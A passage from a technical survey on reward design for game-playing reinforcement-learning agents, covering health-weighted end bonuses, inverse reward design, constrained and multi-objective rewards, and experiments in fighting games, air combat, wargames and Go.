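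Designers can mix these intentions. Toubman presents the graded reward as a remedy for sparse rewards, which makes it a learning aid, but also describes a quick win with a single missile as the most desirable outcome. The experiment compares reward functions by win rate, and the graded reward did no better than a plain reward for winning. If quick wins with few missiles are part of the goal, win rates don't measure everything the designer wanted.

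Only a designer who counts health as part of good play has a reason to accept fewer wins in the final fight in return for ending it with more health.

### The end reward as the value of what follows

Training on single fights cuts off everything after the win. The designer can put it back by making the end reward equal to what the agent can still expect to earn from the state in which it enters the next fight:

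- win with health fraction f: V(f), the chance of completing the rest of the run from there
- loss: 0

The expected reward for one fight is then the chance of winning it and going on to complete the run, so the agent has the same goal as if it trained on the whole series.

Suppose an agent completes the run 10% of the time if it enters the next fight with one-fifth of its health, 50% of the time with half, and 60% of the time with full health. These numbers are invented, but their shape is plausible because a little more health helps an agent more when it is near death than when it is nearly healthy. The table compares these values with a straight line through the lowest and highest. The last column assumes that the agent recovers 30% of full health before the next fight, up to the maximum, and that V rises linearly between the three values.

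| Health left after the win | Chance of completing the run | Straight-line value | Chance with healing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Half | 50% | 29% | 56% |
| Full | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Going from half health to full raises the agent's chances by 10 percentage points, but the straight line adds 31. Going from one-fifth to half raises them by 40 points, but the line adds only 19. A linear bonus therefore rewards health too much in the top half of the bar and too little between one-fifth and half.

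A linear bonus can lead the agent to choose a plan that completes the run less often. Suppose one plan always finishes the fight with half health, while another finishes with one-fifth or full health, each half the time. If both plans always win the fight, a linear bonus favours the second, which leaves 60% of health on average instead of 50%. But the second plan completes the run only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for the first.

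The fixed reward for winning causes a separate error. With the usual formula and c = 1, a win at full health earns 3 more than a loss and a win at half health earns 2.5 more. These rewards have the same ratio as the chances of completing the run after each win, 60% and 50%, so c = 1 is right for this comparison. But a win at one-fifth health earns 2.2 more than a loss, or 73% as much as a full-health win, when it should earn about 17% as much because it leaves only a 10% chance of completing the run. The agent would take a certain win at one-fifth health over an even chance of winning at full health, although the even chance gives it a 30% chance of completing the run. No choice of c fixes this, because even a very large c leaves the win at one-fifth health worth more than a fifth as much as the full-health win.

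If the designer values health as a resource for later fights, they shouldn't count every lost practice fight against the bonus. Some of those losses are necessary for the agent to reach later fights healthy enough to win them.

Healing between fights makes it less valuable to finish a fight with more health. With the healing in the table, the gap between one-fifth and full health shrinks from 50 points to 10, and health above 70% is worth nothing because the agent would have recovered it anyway. If the agent always healed completely, the right bonus would be zero. Spare health still has some value at Slay the Spire's rest sites, because a healthy player can upgrade a card instead of healing.

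V also depends on the deck, the potions and the fights still to come, so one curve can't be exact for a whole run. The curve changes during training too, because a stronger agent needs less health to finish, so a curve measured from early play will overstate how much health matters to a later version of the agent.

### Which health to count

When a team has several units, the designer also has to choose how to combine their health, and that choice can reverse the agent's incentive to keep a wounded unit alive. Suppose a team has two units, with 100 and 20 health. Letting the weaker unit die raises the survivors' average health from 60 to 100, so an agent rewarded for that average gains from the death. An agent rewarded for the team's total health loses, because the total falls from 120 to 100.

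Counting dead units as zero removes this incentive, since the average then falls from 60 to 50. *TABX* also averages over the whole team, including dead units, but first divides each unit's health by that unit's maximum. Its archer has a maximum of 40 health and its mammoth 685, so one point of the archer's health counts about 17 times as much as one point of the mammoth's. This average suits a designer who wants every unit to survive in good condition, while total health suits one who cares how much more damage the team can absorb.

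Neither measures how well the team can still fight. In many games a unit does full damage until it dies, so two units with 60 health each can deal twice as much damage as one unit with 120. A designer who treats remaining health as a resource would probably want to account for this, for example by weighting each unit's health by the damage it deals.

### Inferring the goal from the written reward

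Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat inferring a designer's intent as a statistical problem, which they call inverse reward design. They take the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer wrote it for. Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward.

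In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as winning and health left. The designer has true weights w* and writes proxy weights w̃, and the probability of writing a particular proxy is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The designer picks a proxy at random when β is zero, and nearly always picks one that works well in training when β is large.

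The inference step uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written proxy, w̃, to the true weights. Each candidate for the true weights gets a probability proportional to its prior probability times P(w̃ | candidate). To compute P(w̃ | candidate) exactly, the algorithm has to compare the written proxy with every other proxy the designer could have written, and find out how an agent would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this by sampling a limited set of proxies. They also try a shortcut that treats the behaviour produced by the proxy as if it were expert demonstrations.

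"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a small grid world. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava, but the training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer forgets to penalise lava because there is none. The test map is 5% lava, and a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through it. With inverse reward design, the robot infers that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence of what the designer wants it to do about lava. It then plans cautiously, choosing the route that does best under the worst of the plausible rewards.

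The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal ones, even when they had only raw sensor-like readings and no direct signal for lava. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify the terrain and could mistake lava for the target. The designers in these experiments were simulated, so the results support the inference method but don't test its assumption about how people write rewards. Cautious planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good.

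A health bonus tuned on easy fights has a similar gap. Suppose an agent wins every fight, finishing with 90% of its health if the weight c is positive and 60% if c is zero. The designer considers weights of 0, 0.1, 1 and 3, and writes 1. If each is equally likely beforehand to be the true weight and β is 5, the inference gives them probabilities of 22%, 22%, 27% and 29%, in that order. The designer probably cares about health, but the choice of 1 is weak evidence of that and almost no evidence of how much. The probabilities would be the same if the designer had written 0.1 or 3, because all three positive weights lead to the same play.

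The differences appear in a hard fight, such as the earlier choice between plan A (90% wins, 30% of health left) and plan B (90% of health left). If B wins 75% of the time, the two plans are equally good at c = 0.74. An agent that takes the written weight of 1 literally therefore chooses B, giving up 15 wins in every 100 fights because of a number the designer never had to think about.

Cautious planning can lead to either choice, depending on how the agent measures reward. If it compares raw rewards, its worst case is a true weight of 0, and it picks A. If it measures each reward against what it achieved in training, its worst case is a true weight of 3, and it picks B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that cautious planning depends on such a reference point, and that the comparison with training worked best in their lava world. They also expect follow-up questions to be an important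 use of the method, and for the health bonus it would be better to ask the designer.

Another remedy is to collect evidence from more than one kind of fight. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the algorithm infers one true reward from all of them. If a designer tuned a weight for the hard fight above and was satisfied with plan A, we could infer that the true weight is probably below 0.74, which we could not learn from the easy fight.

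What the bonus reveals about intent depends partly on the assumption that designers tune rewards to their training environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the written reward as an approximation of an unknown true one, but assumes that, given the true reward, the approximation is independent of the environment. This independence assumption fits a formula copied from another project better than a weight chosen by watching an agent win one easy fight.

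A bonus meant as a learning aid could also mislead the inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version of the inference assumes that the designer expects a nearly optimal agent, so if the designer added the health term to help a weak learner, the method would wrongly treat the term as evidence that the designer cares about health. A more realistic model of the learner could in principle correct this error.

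### Where the trade-off belongs

Designers who know what they want still disagree about how the reward should express it. Some would reward only winning, some would build the trade-off between winning and health into one reward, and some would keep the two separate.

The case for rewarding only wins is that everyone agrees that a win is good, while any weight on health is a guess. Toubman notes that the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and that judging positions in the middle of an air battle is still an unsolved problem. If health matters because it helps the agent win later, an agent that plays the whole series can learn that without a bonus.

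A win-only reward can teach an agent the value of remaining health only if the agent trains on the whole series of fights. In a single practice fight, it treats a win with 1 HP left as equal to an unhurt one, which is a worse estimate of that value than most bonuses give. In a full run of Slay the Spire, the algorithm would have to spread credit for one final result over roughly a thousand actions. A designer who values a clean win for its own sake also has a goal that the win rate doesn't measure.

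Those who want the trade-off in the reward can appeal to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and also attitudes to risk. This is practical for a health bonus because the designer has to decide how much remaining health counts relative to a win, and any standard learning algorithm can then use that weighting.

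Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a weighted sum can miss some of the best compromises. Three plans for a fight show how:

| Plan | Win rate | Health left after wins |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% |
| Balanced | 75% | 50% |
| Defensive | 60% | 90% |

With a linear bonus, the aggressive plan scores highest when c is below about 2.2, and the defensive plan scores highest when c is above that. No value of c makes the balanced plan score highest. Yet if each plan always leaves exactly the health shown, and V is the invented curve from earlier, the balanced plan completes the run 38% of the time, the defensive plan 35% and the aggressive plan 21%.

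The example counts against a linear bonus, but not against a single reward, because V(f) is also a single number and a designer who uses it as the end reward gets the balanced plan.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that one number cannot in general express a strict priority, such as winning as often as possible and using health only to break ties. In a game with finitely many states and actions, a small enough health weight c does produce that priority, provided the agent can still learn from so weak a health signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, specifies more generally the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

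The remaining view is that the designer should state a limit instead of a weight, such as winning as often as possible while keeping at least half health on average. Researchers call this a constrained problem. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach in video games in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, in every combination. With only the marker requirement, the agent met it at all seven weights and also navigated well at many of them. With two requirements, 2 of 49 combinations worked, and with all three, none of 343 did.

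In an alternative approach, the designer states how often each behaviour should occur, and the algorithm sets the weights. It raises a behaviour's weight while the agent is breaking the limit on that behaviour and lowers it once the agent complies. A stated frequency is easier to reason about than a penalty of unknown size, but the argument for this approach is weaker when the reward has only one health term, because the designer can try seven values for its weight.

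Constraints can also fail. When Roy and colleagues imposed five at once, the agent met them all but never learned to reach the goal. It succeeded only after they added a constraint that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes. In another test, they set a limit the agent could not meet, and the weight on that constraint kept growing until learning collapsed. They fixed this by capping the weights relative to each other. Requiring an agent to win with 80% of its health left could cause the same collapse if the fight can't be won with that much health.

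If a health limit covers only the fights the agent wins, the agent can meet it more easily by losing fights it would have won narrowly. Counting losses as zero health removes this loophole.

A designer generally cannot enforce a limit by finding the weight at which it holds and using that weight as an ordinary bonus. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a technical blog post, explains why. Suppose a designer wants at least 75% wins and otherwise as much health as possible, counting a loss as zero. The best approach uses the aggressive plan in half of the fights and the defensive plan in the rest, which wins 75% of the time and leaves 54% of health after wins. The balanced plan wins just as often but leaves only 50%. When the weight c is about 2.2, the aggressive and defensive plans tie, so the agent has no reason to mix them in any particular proportion. At any other weight,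 it always uses the same plan. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no single fixed reward can express the goals in a broad class that includes constrained problems.

A designer may not want an agent that chooses at random, however, and the same blog post concedes that random choices are hard to justify where people expect consistent or explainable behaviour. It also argues that single-reward methods remain useful, because an algorithm can solve a constrained problem by training on a weighted reward and repeatedly adjusting the weights.

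The strongest objection to a limit is that it also sets a trade-off. A minimum of 50% health makes it worth losing almost any number of fights to avoid ending below that level, while giving no value to additional health above it. The designer still has to justify choosing 50%. On the resource reading, the value of health doesn't change abruptly at a set level.

Vamplew and colleagues would keep winning and health as separate scores throughout training, so that the agent can learn policies for several trade-offs at once. A designer could then ask for careful play early in a run and for wins regardless of health against the last boss, without retraining the agent. This suits designers who don't yet know how much health they would trade for a win, or who expect that to change. They still have to choose a trade-off before the agent plays, but they can first see how each one affects the number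 of wins.

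## Experiments that change how much health counts

The most direct way to learn what a health weight does is to train the same agent under several weights and compare how it plays. Researchers have tried versions of this in fighting games, simulated air combat and a wargame, but none of these experiments varies only the health-weighted end bonus. Nearly all of them changed rewards given during the fight, and most changed several reward terms at once. The results are still relevant to the end bonus because penalties for lost health add up to something close to it.

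### Learning to defend before learning to attack

Graepel, Herbrich and Gold (2004), in *Learning to Fight*, trained an agent for Tao Feng, a commercial fighting game for the Xbox, by having it fight the game's built-in opponent. After each action, the agent received a reward that depended on the health both fighters had just lost. The researchers tried two formulas:

- aggressive: 0.7 × opponent's loss − 0.3 × agent's loss
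- aikido: −0.5 × (opponent's loss + agent's loss)

Neither formula adds anything for winning. With the aggressive reward, the agent earns a positive net reward whenever it deals more than three-sevenths (43%) of the damage it takes, so it can collect reward throughout a fight it loses.

The agent estimated a value for each action and then picked actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value). A larger β makes it favor actions with higher estimated values more strongly. With only two actions whose values differed by 1, it would pick the higher-valued one 88% of the time at β = 2 and 73% of the time at β = 1.

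At β = 2, the agent with the aggressive reward became defensive. A random policy lost about one unit of reward per second. Training cut the loss to about 0.2 per second, but then the agent stopped improving and still preferred moves such as blocking and stepping aside. Graepel and colleagues think it was stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, because it explored too little to discover the attacks it needed to win. This is plausible because blocking reduces damage at once, while an attack earns reward only if it lands, and an untrained agent's attacks often miss. With this reward, however, a purely defensive agent can score at most zero.

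At β = 1 the agent learned more slowly, but it discovered the value of attacking around episode 30,000. It eventually gained about 0.1 per second, with what Graepel and colleagues describe as a winning policy. The health weights were the same in both runs, so an agent's passivity doesn't prove that its reward overweights health. Replacing the agent's linear value estimates with a small neural network at β = 2 left performance about the same.

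The experiment is old and has two other limits. The paper shows only one learning curve per setting, so chance may account for some of the difference. With a discount factor of 0.8 per action, a reward lost half its value in about three actions, so the agent had little reason to accept damage now for an advantage later.

In a more recent fighting-game study, the agent's passivity did depend on the weight. Halina and Guzdial (2022), in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, wrote three rewards for FightingICE, a fighting game built for research. All three gave +1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss and −1 at every step. They differed in what they added during the fight:

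- aggressive: +100 when the agent deals damage
- balanced: +100 when the agent deals damage, −50 when it takes damage
- counter: +100 when the agent hits an opponent who is in the middle of a move

Halina and Guzdial first weighted damage dealt and damage taken equally in the balanced reward, but the agent got trapped in a local optimum, so they gave damage taken half the weight. They also found that all three agents needed the penalty of 1 per step to behave reasonably. Without it, the agents stalled or repeated the same actions in loops. The aggressive agent's reward had no penalty for taking damage, so an agent can stall even without a health penalty.

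The aggressive and balanced rewards differ in a single term, so they offer the cleanest comparison of health weights in this group of studies. The balanced agent threw more projectiles and sometimes used faster kicks. Halina and Guzdial suggest that the penalty for taking damage explains its preference for projectiles. In a tournament of six agents, the balanced agent won 26 matches and lost 24, while the aggressive one won 12 and lost 38. Each won five of their ten matches against each other.

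Those records are limited evidence because only one agent was trained per reward, always against an opponent that moved at random. The penalty also depended on the number of hits taken, regardless of how much health each hit removed. All three agents learned much the same plan, using a wide-reaching uppercut early in the round and then throwing projectiles. Yet when Halina and Guzdial gave the aggressive and balanced agents 10,000 randomly generated situations, the two chose different actions in 88% of them. Many of those situations may never arise when a trained agent plays, so this figure is a poor guide to how different the two would look to an opponent.

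The other three agents in the tournament had no time penalty in their final training, because Halina and Guzdial didn't want to rule out strategies that win when time runs out. These agents had first learned to act differently from one another and then trained for wins and losses alone. Together they won 85 matches, while the agents with hand-written rewards won 60. The early training may have given them enough variety to learn without rewards for damage, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the early training.

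### Training for a fighting style

Some designers change the weights to get opponents that fight in different ways. Graepel and colleagues' aikido reward is an extreme case. It raises the penalty for damage to the agent from 0.3 to 0.5 and turns the reward for hurting the opponent into a penalty. An agent that beat an opponent from full health would lose half a health bar's worth of reward for doing so.

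The aikido agent learned to combine sidestepping and blocking so well that it reached the maximum reward of zero, meaning neither fighter lost health. Graepel and colleagues say it exploited a gap in the built-in opponent's rules. The result shows that an agent can learn to avoid all damage from a predictable opponent when it has no reason to fight back. It doesn't isolate the effect of the heavier penalty on the agent's own damage from that of the other change.

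The largest experiment with fighting styles comes from NCSOFT, the company behind the online game Blade & Soul. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained for the game's one-on-one duels, which last at most three minutes. The basic reward is +10 for a win or −10 for a loss, plus every change in the agent's health and minus every change in the opponent's, with a full health bar worth 10. The researchers chose this reward because they assumed that a better player wins more often and with more health left.

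Added up over a fight that starts at full health and ends in a knockout, without discounting, this comes to:

- win: 10 + 10 × (fraction of health the agent has left)
- loss: −10 − 10 × (fraction of health the opponent has left)

Dividing by 10 gives the zero-sum health-weighted bonus described earlier, with c = 1. But Oh and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.995 per tenth of a second. If the discount applies at every step, a reward loses half its value in about 14 seconds, so early in a fight, damage counts for much more than the result.

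Oh and colleagues then created three playing styles by changing three settings. They used game length to measure how defensively each agent played.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average game length | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
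| Games won against a baseline agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The defensive agent's games almost always ran to the three-minute limit. That agent put extra weight on its own health, but it also had no time or distance penalty, so the health weight alone may not explain the long games. The aggressive and balanced agents had the same health weights, and their games still differed by 25 seconds. The time penalty is a strong incentive, since over a full three minutes it would take 14.4 off the aggressive agent's reward, more than the 10 it loses for a defeat.

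The change in health weights was also fairly small. If the two weights keep the same total, moving from 5:5 to 6:4 raises the effective c from 1 to 1.2. Even so, at 6:4 the agent has to deal one and a half times the damage it takes to break even, whereas at 5:5 it only has to deal as much as it takes. That could make an agent hang back, but measuring how much would require an experiment that changed only the ratio.

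The aggressive agent's record against professionals, the study's most striking result, covers only 12 games, and in the preliminary tests the players chose how many games to play against each style. In interviews afterwards, players said that people often need breaks between exchanges, which the aggressive agent never allowed. The aggressive style had the lowest win rate of the three against the baseline agent, a program that needs no breaks. The results are weak evidence that a lower weight on health makes an agent stronger, especially because the aggressive and balanced agents had the same health weights.

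All three styles beat the baseline, which had trained with only the basic reward and against its own earlier versions. The three styles had also trained against one another, which helped the defensive agent most. In a separate test against the other two styles, a defensive agent won 56.5% of its games if it had trained only against earlier versions of itself, and 75.3% if it had trained against all three styles. For the aggressive agent, the figures were 64.7% and 64.8%. Oh and colleagues explain that an attacker forces a fight on any opponent, so it gains similar experience whoever it meets. The effect of a defensive reward may depend heavily on the opponents an agent trains against.

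A reward can also be called defensive without giving health more weight. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, trained several kinds of agent for Street Fighter II so that a language model could choose a suitable opponent for each human player. Their default and defensive rewards had the same health coefficient, 1.0, but the defensive one also rewarded keeping away and throwing projectiles, and it removed a distance-based bonus on health rewards. The defensive agent kept a noticeably greater distance than the default agent and used projectiles slightly more often, as the new terms encouraged. Because the health coefficient stayed the same, the comparison does not show the effect of changing it.

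Wang and colleagues list seven reward settings, and only one changes the health coefficient. It sets the coefficient to 0 for an agent that imitates a beginner mashing buttons, but also changes the agent's rewards and penalties for different attacks. Their parameter table gives a discount factor of 0.1. If that isn't a misprint, a reward two decisions away keeps only 1% of its value, so these agents would respond very little to an end bonus anyway.

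### Penalties that leave games undecided

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), aircraft have no health bar, and a hit either destroys an aircraft or does nothing. The standard reward for fighting gives an agent between 1 and 2 for destroying an opponent. It subtracts 2 if an opponent destroys the agent, 2 if the agent destroys a teammate and 5 if the agent leaves the map.

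Selmonaj and colleagues tested a version that also subtracts 2 from the reward of the teammate who was hit, expecting the agents to become more careful. In 1,000 simulated fights between teams of two, the agents shot down fewer teammates. They also destroyed slightly fewer opponents, and more fights ended in a draw, with at least one aircraft on each side still flying when time ran out. The researchers concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire makes a team more effective, and kept the standard reward.

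Because only one term changed, this is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the fighting-game comparisons. However, the penalty was for a specific accident, and a designer might accept a few more draws in exchange for fewer accidents.

In the same study, rewarding agents for keeping away from opponents shortened their survival. The researchers trained a separate policy to escape, at first with only the penalties for being destroyed, hitting a teammate or leaving the map. They then added 0.1 at each step when the agent was more than 13 km from its opponents and subtracted 0.1 when it was within 6 km. A further version applied these distance rewards and penalties only at certain speeds. Agents trained with the original penalties alone survived longest, and those trained with the speed-dependent version flew faster and left the map more often.

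This happens because an agent can offset the penalty for being destroyed by spending 20 steps at long range, and the penalty for leaving the map by spending 50, while an episode lasts up to 300 steps. Selmonaj and colleagues also explain that an agent can be destroyed and still finish with a positive total reward. Rewarding health at every step could cause the same problem, but a one-time bonus for a win could not.

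The wargame *MiniHedgemony* shows how caution can spread to both sides. Two Stanford students built it as a simplified version of Hedgemony, a game the research organisation RAND created for defence planners. Two players divide limited resources among competing needs over 20 turns, choosing their moves at the same time. The students compared a reward based on the game's own scoring with two altered versions. One penalised unfavourable outcomes more strongly, and the other penalised unnecessary or expensive actions.

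Agents improved steadily only with the game's own scoring. With the altered rewards, they often became passive and let the clock run out, and in several runs both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing. According to the students, the game already rewards caution, so the new terms rewarded it a second time.

A simpler contest shows how a heavier penalty for losing can produce this. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −L and a timeout scores 0. Fighting is better than waiting only for a player whose chance of winning is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% when L is 1 and 75% when L is 3. Two players can't both have a 75% chance of beating each other, so when L is 3, at least one of them would rather run out the clock. If they are evenly matched, both would.

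It is hard to judge how far this applies to the students' agents, because their report gives neither the size of the penalties nor the timeout rates. They had also planned to compare playing styles only among rewards under which later agents reliably beat earlier ones, and the altered rewards never met that condition. The project therefore describes training that failed, and a longer or better-tuned run might have turned out differently. A health-weighted bonus also works differently from a heavier penalty for losing. If health matters only after a win, a heavier penalty makes the agent less willing to risk a defeat to save health.

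### The missing test of the end bonus

Most of these experiments changed rewards during the fight, and only one changed a penalty for damage to the agent while holding the rest of the reward fixed.

| Study | What changed | When it applied | Own-damage weight changed alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graepel and colleagues | Weights on both fighters' health | After each action | No |
| Halina and Guzdial | Penalty for taking a hit (aggressive and balanced agents) | During the fight | Yes, but by number of hits |
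| Oh and colleagues | Health ratio, time and distance penalties | During the fight | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Distance and projectile terms | During the fight | No |
| Selmonaj and colleagues | Penalty for the victim of friendly fire | When it happened | No health bar |
| *MiniHedgemony* | Penalty for bad outcomes, cost of actions | Action costs during the game, timing of outcome penalties not given | No |

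Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2019) make the purest published use of the bonus in *DeepCrawl*, a dungeon game whose enemies are learning agents. They reward a win with 10 times the fraction of health the agent has left. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and attempting an impossible move subtracts another 0.1. They say the health factor helps the agent learn the importance of health as fast as possible, because the implicit goal of this type of game is to win with as much health as possible.

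Unlike the earlier formulas, this one has no fixed reward for winning and no penalty for losing. Apart from a small penalty for each step, the agent maximises its win rate times its average health after wins. Between the earlier plans A and B, it would choose B even if B won only 31% of its fights, against A's 90%. Health runs from 0 to 20, so each point is worth 0.5, and the agent would take up to 50 extra steps to save one point.

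The agents may rarely have faced such a choice in training. Their opponent always moved at random, and in the first phase it had a single point of health. Players of the finished game gave an average rating of 6.18 out of 7 to the statement that the enemies follow a strategy, so the reward can produce convincing opponents. Sestini and colleagues compare training with and without the gradual increase in difficulty, but this doesn't show what the agents would have learned from a flat reward for winning.

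StarCraft is another natural place to look, because many researchers train agents to control small groups of units in its battles. Their rewards give very different weights to the agent's own health:

- *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) gives it no weight. The reward is the share of enemy health removed, plus four times the share of enemy units killed, plus 8 for a win. Ties and timeouts count as losses.
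- *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) subtracts the agent's own losses from the damage it deals, with a scaling factor to balance the two armies' total health.
- *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) gives each group of units 1 point for every 1% of enemy health lost and subtracts 1 for every 1% of its own side's. It also adds 10 when the agent's side takes the lead and subtracts 10 when it loses it.

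These projects also use different learning methods, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the health weight. The 2018 project tests a penalty of 0.5 for moving in a direction where there are no other units and reports a large effect on learning, but this test does not measure the effect of the health weight. In FightLadder, Li and colleagues used their two aggressiveness settings in different games, so the effect of the setting cannot be separated from the effect of the game.

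Rewards for Pokémon battles vary just as much. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) uses a software library's default reward, which weights health at 0.1 and fainted Pokémon at 0.0125, and gives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) weights the outcome at 100, net health gained at 1, net knockouts at 1, and conditions such as poison at 0.5. If both rewards measure health per Pokémon, health counts about ten times as much relative to a win in the 2024 reward. Each project describes only one set of weights.

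Even the very small health weight in the 2025 reward seems to have affected play. The researchers intended the game's result to dominate the reward, but noticed that agents tended to "cling to life" in clearly lost positions by using moves that restore health. This is probably because once every move leads to defeat, the outcome term is the same for every move and only the small terms differ. The healing doesn't reduce the number of wins, but it makes lost games longer. A health bonus given only for wins would not give agents this reason to heal in a hopeless position.

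A direct test would train the same agent with several values of c, including zero, and report its win rate and its health after wins separately. Each value would need several training runs, because agents trained with the same reward can learn different policies. *TABX* averages its benchmark results over five runs. It lets users change units, terrain, scripted opponents and physics without editing code, but not reward weights. The test would be simple to run in Mini-spire, which has an adjustable health coefficient, but its one fight is too easy. A useful test needs fights in which saving health makes winning less likely.

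## Experiments that reward winning margins and unused budget

Researchers have come closer to that test outside combat. Some board-game programs earn more for winning by a larger margin, and some language models earn more for a correct answer that uses fewer words. Both rewards have the form of the health-weighted bonus:

- success: a fixed reward + weight × (margin of victory, or share of the budget left unused)
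- failure: a lower reward

In these experiments, the bonus depends on points on a board or unused words instead of health. They are cleaner than the fighting-game experiments because several of them change only the bonus and report the success rate separately from the margin or the length.

### From counting points to counting wins

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, but early programs chose moves by estimating how much territory each side would get. K.-H. Chen (2004) objected that human players who are ahead avoid invasions and fights to reduce uncertainty. A program that counts territory may invade even when it is comfortably ahead, because its estimate of the opponent's territory drops sharply after the invasion.

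Suppose a quiet move wins by 1 point for certain, while an invasion wins by 20 points 60% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The invasion averages +8 points, so a program that maximises points chooses it and loses 40% of the games it could have won. K.-H. Chen proposed estimating the probability of winning instead. When programs began to judge positions by playing many random games from them, some programmers still averaged the final scores, while others counted wins.

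AlphaGo, whose reward counted only wins and losses, became stronger than any human, but it played needlessly loose moves near the end of games it was winning. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain why by modelling the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the expected lead:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

The number β is larger when the final score is more certain. With β at 1, going from one point ahead to one point behind cuts the chance of winning from 73% to 27%, while going from ten points ahead to eight lowers it by about 0.03 percentage points. A program's estimates are rarely accurate enough to detect such a small difference, so it chooses almost arbitrarily between a move that keeps the two points and one that loses them. Similarly, once a combat agent with a plain win-or-loss reward wins every fight, it has little basis for choosing between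 moves that keep its health and moves that lose some.

Loose moves don't turn wins into losses as long as the program's estimate of its chances is right. A poster in the Go forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* suggested that extra points could act as a buffer against the program's blind spots. The poster proposed choosing the move with the larger margin whenever it lowers the chance of winning by only a tiny amount, such as 0.01%.

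SAI, a program built by Morandin and colleagues, handles the problem by adding imaginary points to the opponent's score and maximising its chance of winning the resulting closer game. At the most extreme setting, it treats every position as balanced and plays for every point. Morandin and colleagues report that when human players checked its play, SAI made fewer loose moves than Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero.

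In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of the Go program Leela Zero on points alone. It learned to predict and maximise the final score difference over 1.4 million games against itself on a 9×9 board. It ended up roughly 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. It also lost 14 of its 15 games against a strong amateur, despite having held a clear advantage in several of them.

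The amateur's analysis of those games fits K.-H. Chen's objection. In balanced positions, the program often played to extend its lead instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result. The size of the gap is less certain evidence, because SAI also differs from Leela Zero in its network and in how it generates training games. Pasqualini and colleagues promoted a new version of their program only if it won at least 55% of its games against the old one, so the program kept the habits it had learned from the score reward even though its versions were selected for winning.

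A reward for points also changes how a program should behave when it is losing. Metta (2023), in *Score vs. winrate in score-based games*, shows that a player who cares only about winning should choose moves with more variable scores when behind. Suppose a player is 10 points behind, and a gamble will gain 12 points or lose 30 with equal probability. The gamble wins half the time but leaves the player 19 points behind on average, so a program that maximises points would not take it. With a health bonus given only for wins, a losing program still has reason to gamble, since every loss scores the same −1. FightLadder's end penalty weakens that reason because it grows with the opponent's remaining health.

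Rewarding points can work better than rewarding wins. In 2021, *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* compared the two in Carcassonne, a board game in which players score points by placing tiles. The program that searched for a larger score difference beat the one that searched for wins by 48 games to 2 when it moved second, and by 45 to 4 when it moved first. Each had only 400 simulated games to work with, and a score carries more information than a win or a loss. Part of the advantage may also come from reduced exploration, because score differences are much larger numbers than +1 and −1, and a standard search explores less with larger rewards unless the programmer rescales them.

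### KataGo's bounded score term

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by playing itself, rewards both winning and points. Its developer, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, adds two terms to value a finished game:

- result: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss
- score: w × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

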